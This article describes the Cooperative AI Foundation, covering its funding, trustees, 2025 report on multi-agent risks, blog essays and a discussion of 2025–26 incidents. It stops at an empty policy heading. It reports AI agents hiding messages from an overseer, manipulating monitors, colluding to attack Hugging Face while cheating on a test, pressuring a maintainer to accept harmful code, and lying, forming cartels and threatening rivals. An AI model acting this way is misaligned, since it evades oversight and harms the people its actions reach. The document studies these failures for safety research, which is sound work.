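# The Cooperative AI Foundation: its blog, newsletter, reports and grants on multi-agent AI risk

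## Who set up the Cooperative AI Foundation, and why?

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a British charity that funds and carries out research on how AI systems cooperate with one another and with people. A group of researchers and a Swiss philanthropic funder founded it in 2021. Its mission is to improve "the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all". CAIF publishes a blog, a newsletter, policy memos, calls for research proposals and recorded seminars, and in February 2025 it released a long report on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. It had an average of six employees in 2024.

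A few terms recur in everything CAIF publishes. An agent is an AI system that takes actions to pursue a task with some independence from its user, such as a program that books a trip rather than only suggesting one. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact and adapt to one another. In most current systems, as CAIF notes in *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a single principal runs all the agents, but agents with different principals are beginning to interact on shared digital infrastructure. These interactions are usually mixed-motive settings, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two agents haggling over a used car both want a sale but want different prices.

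### The two founding texts

The research agenda is older than the charity. Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, and seven researchers at the AI company DeepMind wrote its first text, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020), for a December 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The paper defines the subject as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and his colleagues thought AI researchers had worked mainly on the intelligence of single agents and had neglected the ability of groups to solve shared problems. They expected much of the new work to deal with agents whose interests coincide, but also asked for research on agents with mixed motives, because trust, deception and broken promises become problems among them.

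"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" drew on existing fields. Computer scientists had studied multi-agent systems for decades, and economists had game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. The paper presented Cooperative AI as a bet that people from these areas would make more progress by talking to each other about cooperation in particular. It used the name "Cooperative AI" rather than "multi-agent AI" to make the purpose of the research clear.

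Most of the paper concerns four capabilities, illustrated with self-driving cars. Understanding means grasping what other agents believe, want and can do. For example, a car should be able to judge whether a pedestrian hurrying along while looking at a phone has noticed it. Communication includes building a shared language and coping with mistrust and lies. A car has to read a police officer's wave and warn the vehicles behind it of debris on the road. Commitment is the ability to make a promise that others have reason to believe. In heavy traffic, a driver may open a gap for another car only if that car will cross the lane and not stay in it. Institutions are the rules and structures that support cooperation, from informal norms to legal systems. The example is a congestion charge that AI helps to set.

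A second example applies the same four headings to pandemics. Governments need to understand each other well enough to agree on a fair division of costs, report outbreaks reliably, keep their promises about sharing supplies once a crisis starts, and build international bodies that can support all of this. Dafoe and colleagues conceded that such global problems would not be the field's first concern. The example shows the value of better cooperation but is no evidence that AI can supply it, since some of the obstacles are conflicts of interest between states.

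The second text, *Cooperative AI*, appeared as a comment in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. Dafoe wrote it with Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel. In the opening, which The Living Library reprints, they complained that AI research had long been steeped in "methodological individualism". Self-driving cars, for example, were getting good at handling the physical world but were still novices at coordinating with other cars and with pedestrians. The six writers argued that scientists should therefore think of AI as deeply social. According to a summary by the University of Waterloo, where Larson teaches, they wanted more research on cooperative games, norms, and social tools and infrastructure, and closer ties to psychology, law, history and economics. The comment also announced the new foundation.

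Most people worried about AI safety work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its principal intends. CAIF's 2024 strategy treats cooperation as a separate concern because systems that are perfectly safe on their own can still do harm through their interaction. In a standard example from game theory, two agents draw on a shared resource, and each can either hold back or take as much as possible. If both hold back, each principal gains 3. If both take the maximum, each gains 1. If only one does, its principal gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Taking the maximum is the better choice for each agent whatever the other does (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so two agents that serve their principals faithfully leave each principal with 1 when both could have had 3, and aligning each agent more closely with its own principal does not help.

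The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it establishes only a possibility. How often real agents will face such payoffs is an empirical question, as is whether the contracts and laws that already restrain people will also restrain their agents. CAIF also wants to "control" cooperation between AI systems, not simply encourage it, because some cooperation, such as price-fixing, is unwelcome. This qualification is more prominent in the strategy than in the founding texts.

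### Where the money comes from

In a 2021 version of its website, CAIF described itself as a forthcoming charity with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The funder added that its own focus was research on "how to improve the quality of life of future generations". The funder was founded in 2019 and renamed Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it held about $200 million, according to *Polaris Ventures*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. By March 2025 it had become Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*.

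The funder now describes its aims more specifically. In *Macroscopic Ventures*, on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, it reports deploying up to $100 million a year in grants and investments across AI, long-term risks to society and animal welfare. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million and lists cooperative AI as a way to reduce existential risks from conflict, alongside work on misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people and on the welfare of AI systems. CAIF's public case is wider and covers climate change and better institutions as well as war.

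The charity's finances for its first three full years appear in OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, an extract from the charity register:

| Year | Income | Spending | Reserves at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £2,423,943 | £91,509 | £2,459,138 |
| 2023 | £1,970,726 | £2,345,257 | £2,084,607 |
| 2024 | £2,368,177 | £1,731,887 | £2,720,897 |

CAIF spent about £4.2 million over the three years, roughly two-thirds of it on grants. Almost all its income came from one source. CAIF's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) lists an instalment from Polaris Ventures that exactly equals the year's donations, and describes it as part of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million. CAIF's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) lists $3.0 million from Macroscopic Ventures under a four-year commitment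 of $11.4 million. The two commitments are the same size at the exchange rates of the time, so they are almost certainly one pledge in two currencies. That pledge is probably part of the original $15 million rather than an addition to it, since CAIF was still citing $15 million as its backing in 2026.

CAIF's reserves are large for a charity of its size. It aims to keep at least three months of operating costs, about £150,000, and ended 2024 with eighteen times that, all in cash that earned no interest. Much of the surplus is due to a slow start. The charity registered only in December 2022, and that year it took in £2.4 million and spent less than £92,000.

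Other funders have since joined in. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), CAIF announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation and ARIA is a British government research agency. Google's charitable arm also supports the fund. CAIF evidently wants more funders, since its advertisement for a *Chief Executive Officer* (2026) listed "building a diversified funding base" among the duties.

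### Who governs it

CAIF named five prospective trustees in 2021: Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz of Microsoft, Dario Amodei (who runs the AI company Anthropic) and Ruairi Donnelly. All five became trustees. The 2023 and 2024 accounts list Amodei as a trustee, and he resigned on 1 March 2025.

Most of the board changed that year. On 15 May, Hadfield succeeded Dafoe as chair and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined the board. In *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees*, Norman and Hammond (2025) presented the appointment as a way to connect academic research with practical uses in public life. Donnelly left and Jesse Clifton joined on 6 June. Graepel, who had co-written both founding texts, joined in October (Norman and Hammond, 2025, *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*). Horvitz was still a trustee in the accounts that the board approved in July 2025, but neither OpenCharities nor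 CAIF's website lists him now. That leaves five trustees: Hadfield, Dafoe, Graepel, Tang and Clifton.

Three of the five trustees work for an AI company or for the main funder. Dafoe and Graepel are at Google DeepMind, and Clifton is a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador. There are good reasons to have people from Google DeepMind on the board, since much of the relevant expertise is there and CAIF hopes to influence what such companies build. But it also means that employees of a company that develops agents help govern a charity that studies what can go wrong with them, and the same company is a partner in the 2026 fund. Anthropic's chief executive sat on the earlier board, and Macroscopic, which funded the charity, had invested in Anthropic's Series A and Series B rounds.

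The accounts contain no evidence that these ties distorted any decision. The trustees take no pay, and CAIF reported no transactions with related parties in 2024, though that was before Clifton joined. A committee that includes outside advisers reviews grant applications and makes recommendations, but the trustees decide on larger grants. The threshold for their involvement fell from £200,000 in the 2023 accounts to £50,000 in the 2024 accounts, so their outside interests are relevant to more grants than before.

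CAIF's day-to-day leadership has also changed. From November 2023 a managing director, David Norman, ran CAIF jointly with its research director, Lewis Hammond. In spring 2026, with Norman's post vacant, CAIF advertised for its first chief executive. The reason it gave was that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than the founders had expected, and that its activities, its priorities and even its idea of what cooperative AI means might have to change. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced on 8 September that Brigit Goebelbecker would take up the post in October. Goebelbecker, whose background is in policy and in building organisations, came from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced AI. She had worked on strategy there for two years while the staff grew from dozens to hundreds. Hammond remains research director.

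### How it chooses, and the problem of dual use

CAIF judges possible projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability, three criteria common among effective altruist funders. A project is important if it is likely to make advanced AI more cooperatively intelligent, for everyone's benefit. It is neglected if nobody would otherwise do it, and tractable if the area lends itself to progress. The first two criteria differ from ordinary academic standards. A result may matter a great deal within its discipline but do little for AI systems, and when several groups are racing to solve the same problem, a grant to one of them may only bring the solution sooner. CAIF looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would have been unlikely without its support. This horizon fits poorly with the shorter timelines in its advertisement for a chief executive.

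All three tests depend on what counts as cooperative intelligence. CAIF defines it as the skills required for promoting cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and says a full definition will need more research. The loose definition matters because many of those skills can also be used against others. An agent that understands what others believe and want can cooperate with them better, but it can also deceive and manipulate them better. An agent that can commit to an agreement can commit to a threat in the same way. Dafoe and colleagues had warned in 2020 that groups can use cooperative skill to exclude outsiders, and that learning to cooperate can be hard to separate from learning to coerce.

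CAIF's reply is to aim for differential progress, which means funding research that advances cooperative capabilities faster than dual-use ones. It counts a capability as cooperative if it raises social welfare across a wide range of environments. On this view, a project that somewhat improves the ability to deceive is acceptable if it improves the ability to cooperate much more. CAIF's list of events includes a March 2022 seminar by Clifton, who later became a trustee, and Sammy Martin on the motivation for differential progress and how to measure it.

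This is a sensible rule for choosing between grants. It also fits the test of neglectedness, because if companies are going to build agents that are good at modelling people anyway, a small charity adds little danger by studying the same skill and may add a safeguard that no one else was going to pay for. But the rule doesn't fully answer the objection. CAIF itself describes understanding and commitment as double-edged, and these two abilities make up half of its founding agenda, so the rule cannot separate good capabilities from bad ones at the level of whole abilities. It has to be applied to each project, and someone has to estimate both the good and the harmful effects before the research exists. CAIF also cannot choose who will use the published results.

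The word "welfare" raises a further difficulty. Dafoe and colleagues held that the problem of cooperation is fairly well defined for any given set of agents, but whether an outcome improves welfare depends on who is included in the set. Two pricing agents that keep prices high improve the joint welfare of their principals at the customers' expense. CAIF's standard is therefore "the benefit of all". This is the right correction, but it makes measurement much harder because researchers must also count the effects on people outside the interaction. Some of the necessary measurement has begun, with a focus on harmful capabilities. In November 2026 CAIF scheduled a seminar by Chandler Smith and Qi Guo on how well AI agents can persuade, deceive and coerce one another.

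## What does its 2025 report say can go wrong when AI agents interact?

CAIF's longest publication, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), is a taxonomy of the ways groups of AI agents can fail. It starts from the same claim as CAIF's 2024 strategy, that agents which are safe on their own can still do harm together. CAIF released it on 19 February 2025 as its Technical Report #1. Its 44 authors come from universities, AI companies and safety organisations, and CAIF's research director is the lead author. Thirteen of them were advisers who gave guidance, mostly on particular sections, and according to a notice on the first page, authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim.

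Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. This excludes alignment, as well as cases such as an agent misreading an instruction and deleting the wrong files. An error that grows as one agent passes it to the next is within their scope.

### Three failure modes

The taxonomy sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether they should cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate when they should. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete.

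A small game shows how conflict and collusion are related. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the report. Each agent chooses to cooperate or defect, and the first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in the earlier example of a shared resource, each agent gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents end up with 1 each. Suppose they manage fishing boats for two owners who share a lake, and cooperating means keeping the catch low. If both defect, the stock collapses and both owners lose, which is an example of conflict. Now suppose the agents set prices for two rival shops, and cooperating means keeping prices high. The customers, who do not appear in the table, want both shops to defect, so the 3, 3 outcome is now the failure,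 called collusion. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the agents' rewards alone whether their cooperation is good.

A different game illustrates miscoordination. Two cars must make way for an ambulance, and each scores 1 if both pull to the left or both to the right, and 0 otherwise. Neither has a reason to deceive the other, but if each picks a side at random, they block the road half the time. A single message between them would prevent this. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate or doing so takes too many resources. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents improve, because more capable agents are better at pursuing the incentives that cause them.

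The report defines conflict broadly, as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that someone could improve on without making anyone else worse off, so it includes overfishing as well as war. But the definition excludes some one-sided outcomes, such as 5, 0 in the table, because no other cell makes B better off without making A worse off. An agent could therefore take everything from a compliant neighbour without the result counting as conflict. The report lists extortion as a form of conflict, yet extortion that succeeds without a fight may fall outside the definition for the same reason.

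The report's clearest experimental evidence on conflict comes from Piatti and colleagues, who in 2024 had 15 language models manage a shared lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the best models sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. The evidence on collusion includes a real market, German petrol stations, which began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that margins rose by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with some competition. Hammond and colleagues read this as a strong sign that the algorithms had adapted to collude. They infer this from the margins, without a record of how the algorithms reached their prices, and those algorithms were much simpler than current agents.

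Collusion also matters for AI safety because many safety plans use one AI system to check another. Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that developers could easily keep such systems from colluding by restricting their communication, training data and objectives. Hammond and colleagues reply that hardly anyone has tested whether the plans would still work if the systems tried to collude. They cite an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26% of the time while an equally capable overseer monitored them. GPT-2, a much older model, could not do it at all. The researchers had told the models to hide the messages, so the result is evidence that GPT-4 can collude, not that it is inclined to. It is still evidence against relying on restricted communication alone.

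### Seven risk factors

The rest of the taxonomy covers what Hammond and colleagues call risk factors, the conditions that lead to failure largely regardless of the agents' incentives. None is unique to AI, and people, companies and states have struggled with most of them. But software agents act faster than people and are easy to copy, and their reasons can be harder to inspect.

**Information asymmetries** arise when one agent knows something relevant that another does not. The seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer cannot take the seller's word and may refuse a fair price. In bargaining, an agent that is unsure what the other side will accept has to weigh a better deal against the risk of no deal, and sometimes asks for too much. Smarter agents will not necessarily do better, because the obstacle is a motive to conceal or mislead. In one simulation, a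 trading agent trained only to make a profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about the market.

**Network effects** depend on which agents are connected. Gu and colleagues showed that one doctored image could spread malicious instructions through a network of up to a million agents through their ordinary exchanges. The number of rounds this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. For instance, if each affected agent passed the image to one new agent per round, about 20 rounds would reach a million. The problem is worse when agents are built on the same few underlying models, because they tend to share the same weaknesses.

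**Selection pressures** work over a longer period. Training rewards some behaviours, and developers and users keep the agents that do well and drop the others. Where success means beating rivals, aggression and deceit may spread. Vallinder and Hughes tested this by having groups of agents face a social dilemma over many generations, with later agents inheriting successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at about 70% and declined, while Gemini groups were often below 60%. Because the same pressure affected these models differently, it is hard to predict how selection will affect a new one.

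**Destabilising dynamics** appear because each agent changes its behaviour as it learns, which changes the environment other agents are learning about. Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, settles on the best strategy under modest conditions when one agent uses it alone, but several agents using it can keep adjusting to each other in cycles and never settle. The report's example of instability is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not start it.

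Hammond and colleagues treat **commitment and trust** as a single factor because agents that don't trust each other miss good bargains, and the usual remedy, a binding commitment, can back threats as well as promises. They point out that a commitment is most convincing when no human can cancel it, which gives people a reason to hand dangerous decisions to machines. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders could no longer order it. It might have deterred an attack, but people would have had little chance of stopping it after a false alarm.

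**Emergent agency** means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. For example, a termite colony can build a mound, which no single termite can do. In the report's hypothetical example, moderation bots on a social network gradually shift users' political views, although each bot only filters posts or tries to hold people's attention. Hammond and colleagues call this the most speculative of the seven factors and say they know of no case among advanced AI agents.

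**Multi-agent security** covers attacks that need several agents or target the links between them. Jones and colleagues split a harmful task between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. Together, the models produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. The report's own contributors found in an experiment that a language model will occasionally try to manipulate another AI system that is overseeing it.

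### Two experiments on coordination and error

Where the contributors found no suitable example in history or earlier research, they ran their own experiments. In the first, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. In the simulation, an ambulance approached the two models' cars from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described the scene in words, and each driver model replied with a simple action, such as moving to the right lane. A run failed if the two actions blocked the ambulance. The trained pair failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while copies of GPT-3.5 without this training failed in 2 of 40 (5%).

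The gap is far too large to be chance, but much of it comes from the experiment's design. Two drivers who have learned opposite rules will turn opposite ways, and cars from two such countries rarely share a road. Hammond and colleagues call the experiment simple and say it may not reflect real driving. Its most useful finding may be that training each agent to follow its own local rules correctly made the pair perform much worse than giving neither agent that training.

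The other experiment tested how well information survives a chain of rewrites. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions and answers for each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or in a strictly factual tone. After every rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers, a drop that a test of a single rewrite could easily miss.

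Hammond and colleagues present this as evidence that chains of AI systems spread falsehoods and bias. The scores support a weaker conclusion, because the test does not distinguish between rewrites that changed a fact and rewrites that left it out. The test also did not measure bias, for which they rely on similar work by Acerbi and Stubbersfield, or compare the models with human editors. The experiment fits poorly with the rule about scope, since one model rewriting its own work eight times would presumably lose facts in much the same way. Both experiments used models that were already old in February 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

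### What the report recommends

The recommendations fall under evaluation, mitigation and collaboration. Developers mostly test each system in isolation, and Hammond and colleagues want them to test agents together as well. Such tests would measure how well agents cooperate, whether groups can get round safeguards that work on individual agents, and how closely simulations match real use. Rival companies would have to work together on this while protecting commercial secrets, and the report suggests that governments could help through their AI safety institutes.

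Mitigations include secure protocols for communication between agents, identifiers that let an agent build a reputation, and ways to undo an agent's actions. Agents could also learn to reward one another for cooperating, but when the report appeared, researchers had made this work only with fairly simple learning agents, not with those based on language models.

Collaboration means borrowing from fields that deal with interacting systems. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply, and making prices move in larger steps can make it harder for algorithms to collude. Lawyers would have to work out who pays when several agents cause harm that no developer or user intended or could reasonably have expected. The ideas from finance are the most practical because some are already in use, while most of the others are topics for research.

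Some of the remedies also make other failures more likely. Common conventions would have saved the ambulance, but the more alike agents are, the more likely they are to fail at the same moment. If agents can read each other's code, they can trust each other more easily, but they may also collude more easily. Hammond and colleagues discuss this kind of trade-off at length for commitments, but they do not work out which failure to accept in such cases.

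### How well the taxonomy holds up

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their risk factors overlap and may be incomplete. A larger problem is that the factors are supposed to explain how miscoordination, conflict and collusion come about, but five of the 13 case studies in the report's table, including the flash crash and the news rewrites, belong to none of these three failure modes. This is because some harm comes from agents that are incompetent or vulnerable rather than from agents that pursue their goals well, and the report covers such harm under the risk factors. That is reasonable, but it means that "risk factor" sometimes refers to a cause and sometimes to the failure itself. The taxonomy works well as a checklist for someone designing a system, but it would work less well for counting incidents, because two careful people could file the same event under different headings.

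The report also leaves out almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems, a limitation acknowledged in its conclusion. Agents could mediate disputes, keep a service running when one of them fails, or spread the gains from AI more widely. A regulator deciding whether to allow a particular system would need to weigh these benefits against the dangers, and would need other sources to assess the benefits.

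The taxonomy also does not rank the risks or estimate how likely they are. *New Report*, CAIF's announcement of the publication, says that most of these dynamics "have not yet emerged", but it was written before the incidents of 2026. The case studies range from events in real markets to small experiments with language models, and the seven factors are not equally well supported. The evidence is strongest for network effects and security, where researchers have demonstrated attacks on groups of language models, and weakest for emergent agency.

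### Uptake in later research

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), one of the main reference works on AI risk, sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into 24 subdomains. One subdomain is now "Multi-agent risks". Its definition is close to CAIF's and mentions conflict, collusion, cascading failures, selection pressures, security vulnerabilities and a lack of shared information and trust. The resemblance suggests, but does not prove, that CAIF influenced the definition.

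Only 7% of the 74 frameworks covered such risks, which fits CAIF's complaint that the subject is neglected. But Slattery and colleagues excluded documents devoted to a single category of risk, so the figure measures how often general lists of AI risks include the topic, not how much research exists on it.

The topic looks less neglected among people who build safety tests. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that nine were mainly about multi-agent risks, more than for any of their other nine risk categories. They cite the report's seven risk factors when they introduce the category, but then use their own shorter list, which includes collusion, cascading failures and information leaks.

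Results from some of the benchmarks in the review bear directly on CAIF's central claim, and are good evidence that tests of single agents, or of final answers alone, can miss real problems. In one benchmark, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a centrally managed team of agents. In another, which tracked private data through teams of agents, checking only the final output missed 41.7% of the leaks, because agents had also exposed data in messages to each other and in shared memory.

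The nine benchmarks provide less evidence about how often such problems occur outside the laboratory. All nine ran in sandboxes, which are closed test environments, and gave the agents a limited set of tools. Only two had passed peer review by early 2026. Li and colleagues found no benchmark that tests how failures cascade between agents in systems that people use.

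## What do its blog, newsletter and policy memos argue?

CAIF's blog lists 29 posts: one from 2022, three from 2024, 12 from 2025 and 13 from 2026. Most announce grants, fellowships, trustees or publications, or report on events. By a rough count, only six are mainly research arguments, and four of those appeared between July and September 2026. The blog was busiest that summer, with 11 posts from 8 June to 9 September. Posting then dropped off, and on 5 December CAIF's home page still featured the 9 September post. Staff wrote the main posts on incidents and policy, and three research fellows wrote two of the longest essays.

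CAIF makes its arguments on its blog and seems to use its newsletter mostly to announce events. It invites people to join its mailing list "to stay informed about upcoming events", chiefly the monthly online seminars in which researchers present recent work. The likely readers are researchers and people who hope to enter the field.

### How to measure cooperation, and how to make it pay

Researchers often test whether language models cooperate by having them play the Prisoner's Dilemma, the kind of game described in the previous section with fishing boats and shops. In CAIF's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025), Cecilia Elena Tilli, its associate director for research and grants, argues that this is weak evidence of how advanced agents will behave. The games are too simple to generalise from, and in more complicated ones it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning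 ability. Small changes of wording alter what the models do, even when the payoffs stay the same. The models have probably seen the classic games in training, and they may behave differently when they recognise a test. Tilli also worries that some models cooperate only because they are bad at pursuing goals, which a developer could mistake for safety.

Tilli proposes instead to study the properties of agents one at a time. The essay lists 27 of them in five groups: motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, norms, and strategy. For each property, researchers would ask how it affects the outcome when agents interact, and how much of it a given agent has. For example, Piatti and colleagues found that models managed shared resources more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody did the same. Researchers can test a single property in many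 settings, some of which a model would not easily recognise as tests.

Tilli concedes that the results may depend on how researchers define each property, and suggests using simulations to check the predictions. A more serious problem is that if a group can do things that none of its members would do alone, as CAIF's central claim holds, a list of individual properties will not predict them. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICLR, adds properties that appear only when agents interact. This answers the objection in principle but loses some of the simplicity that made the approach attractive.

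In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026), Emanuel Tewolde, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University with a CAIF fellowship, returns to simple games to ask which rules would make cooperation serve each agent's own interest, taking the agents' goals as given. Contracts are one answer. Suppose the two agents in the previous section's game first agree that any agent that defects must pay the other 3. Defecting alone now brings 2 instead of 5, and cooperating alone brings 3 instead of 0. Each agent still gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Each therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

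A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player in a game strictly prefers another outcome to a Nash equilibrium, contracts and three other mechanisms can each make that outcome stable. The proof does not show whether language models will find that outcome, so the researchers had six models play five games and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. In the scores below, 0 means that everyone defected and 1 means full cooperation.

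| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.072 |
| Reputation, longer record | The partner's past conduct, and that of its past partners | 0.227 |
| Reputation, shorter record | The partner's own recent conduct | 0.321 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again | 0.587 |
| Mediation | Agents can let a third party choose for them | 0.695 |
| Contracts | Payments that depend on what each agent does | 0.801 |

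More information about a partner's history made the result worse, perhaps because the models had trouble interpreting it. The researchers also simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common. Scores rose above 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracts, and fell to 0.021 with no mechanism. Whether selection rewards aggression, a concern raised in the 2025 report, therefore depends a good deal on the rules under which agents compete.

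Tewolde warns that the ranking applies only to these particular versions of the mechanisms. Tilli's point about familiar games applies here too, though it matters less for a comparison that uses the same models and games throughout. A bigger limitation is that the scores count only the players' payoffs. The contract in the example would work just as well for two shops that want to keep prices high. Tewolde raises this problem of collusion and proposes "mechanism cards", which would record how a mechanism performed and what harm it caused. The games also enforce payments automatically, whereas agents with principals in different countries would need someone to collect the payments.

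### What CAIF concludes from the incidents of 2025–26

In the blog post *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), CAIF research strategist William Anderson draws four lessons from three incidents.

The largest took place in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test in which each was meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI. It came out on 26 August, the same day as Anderson's piece, which relied mainly on a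 talk by OpenAI's researchers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mostly responsible was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release.

The other two incidents involved Anthropic models. By Anderson's account, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Mythos 5 had pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code during a cybersecurity test. Copies of the model had also coordinated with other agents across test runs. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used a team of Claude agents for espionage. People directed the espionage, whereas nobody had asked the agents in the two tests to work together.

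Anderson's first lesson, a familiar one from CAIF, is that safe agents can form an unsafe group. The espionage campaign is the clearest example, because safeguards on the individual agents did not stop the harm they did together. The attack on Hugging Face supports the claim less well, because its agents were already misbehaving. Anderson says they probably found the message board only because they were looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the test and used models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. Wijk and colleagues add that the agents that went looking had usually received tasks that an error in the test had made impossible to solve.

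Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But the group did not reach its main goal in the period studied, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Anderson also cites an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where speed counts and one agent's discovery can help another.

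A second worry is that copies of a model may fail together. Harmful ideas could pass from agent to agent, or many agents could react in the same way to something in a shared workplace, such as a company's code. Either could happen without the model having a hidden, lasting goal, so a developer could rule out such goals and still see thousands of agents suddenly change. Wijk and colleagues' figures seem to support this. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. One agent refused to take part, and none tried to alert a human.

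But those 533 agents came from the small minority that had found the board, where cheating was the main topic, so they were not a random sample. They also had similar aims. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the test's scoring system, while only 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. These labels, which the investigators did not check closely, suggest that the agents acted alike mainly because they had the same problem, and less because misbehaviour spread between them. Anderson acknowledges that a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues found the spread of bad ideas between agents easy to limit at present. Anderson advises monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from a different family, which makes sense whether misbehaviour spreads between agents or comes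 from a shared problem.

Anderson's most speculative claim is that rogue groups will tend to have ambitious goals. Agents with such goals need more help, so they have more reason to recruit others. Within a group, the more ambitious goals may spread further. When developers shut groups down, the most persistent ones survive. Anderson calls the evidence from the Hugging Face incident mixed, because the group's goal never went beyond passing its test.

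The evidence for survival is weaker than Anderson suggests. OpenAI had cleared an earlier message board by 6 July, and agents created a new one two days later, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reports. But in Wijk and colleagues' account, the agents behind the new board came from experiments that OpenAI launched after it had erased the old messages, so they reinvented the board rather than inheriting it. That is worrying for a different reason, since it suggests that the behaviour arises easily. They may also have learned the habit, because agents had been using such boards in training since May, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. In any case, persistence is not evidence of ambition, since a group could persist just to pass a test.

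The last lesson concerns training. Agents trained to work well together may also collude. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent helped make them defer to one another, though Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. Rewarding agents for their individual contribution to a team may encourage them to take credit for others' work. Training them to resist exploitation can make them ruthless. After Anthropic introduced such training, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left the training out of a later model, Opus 4.8, which is good evidence for the trade-off. But Anthropic also left out some business training, so the cause is not certain. Anderson adds that penalising whatever a monitor catches could teach models to hide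 bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

### Policy proposals

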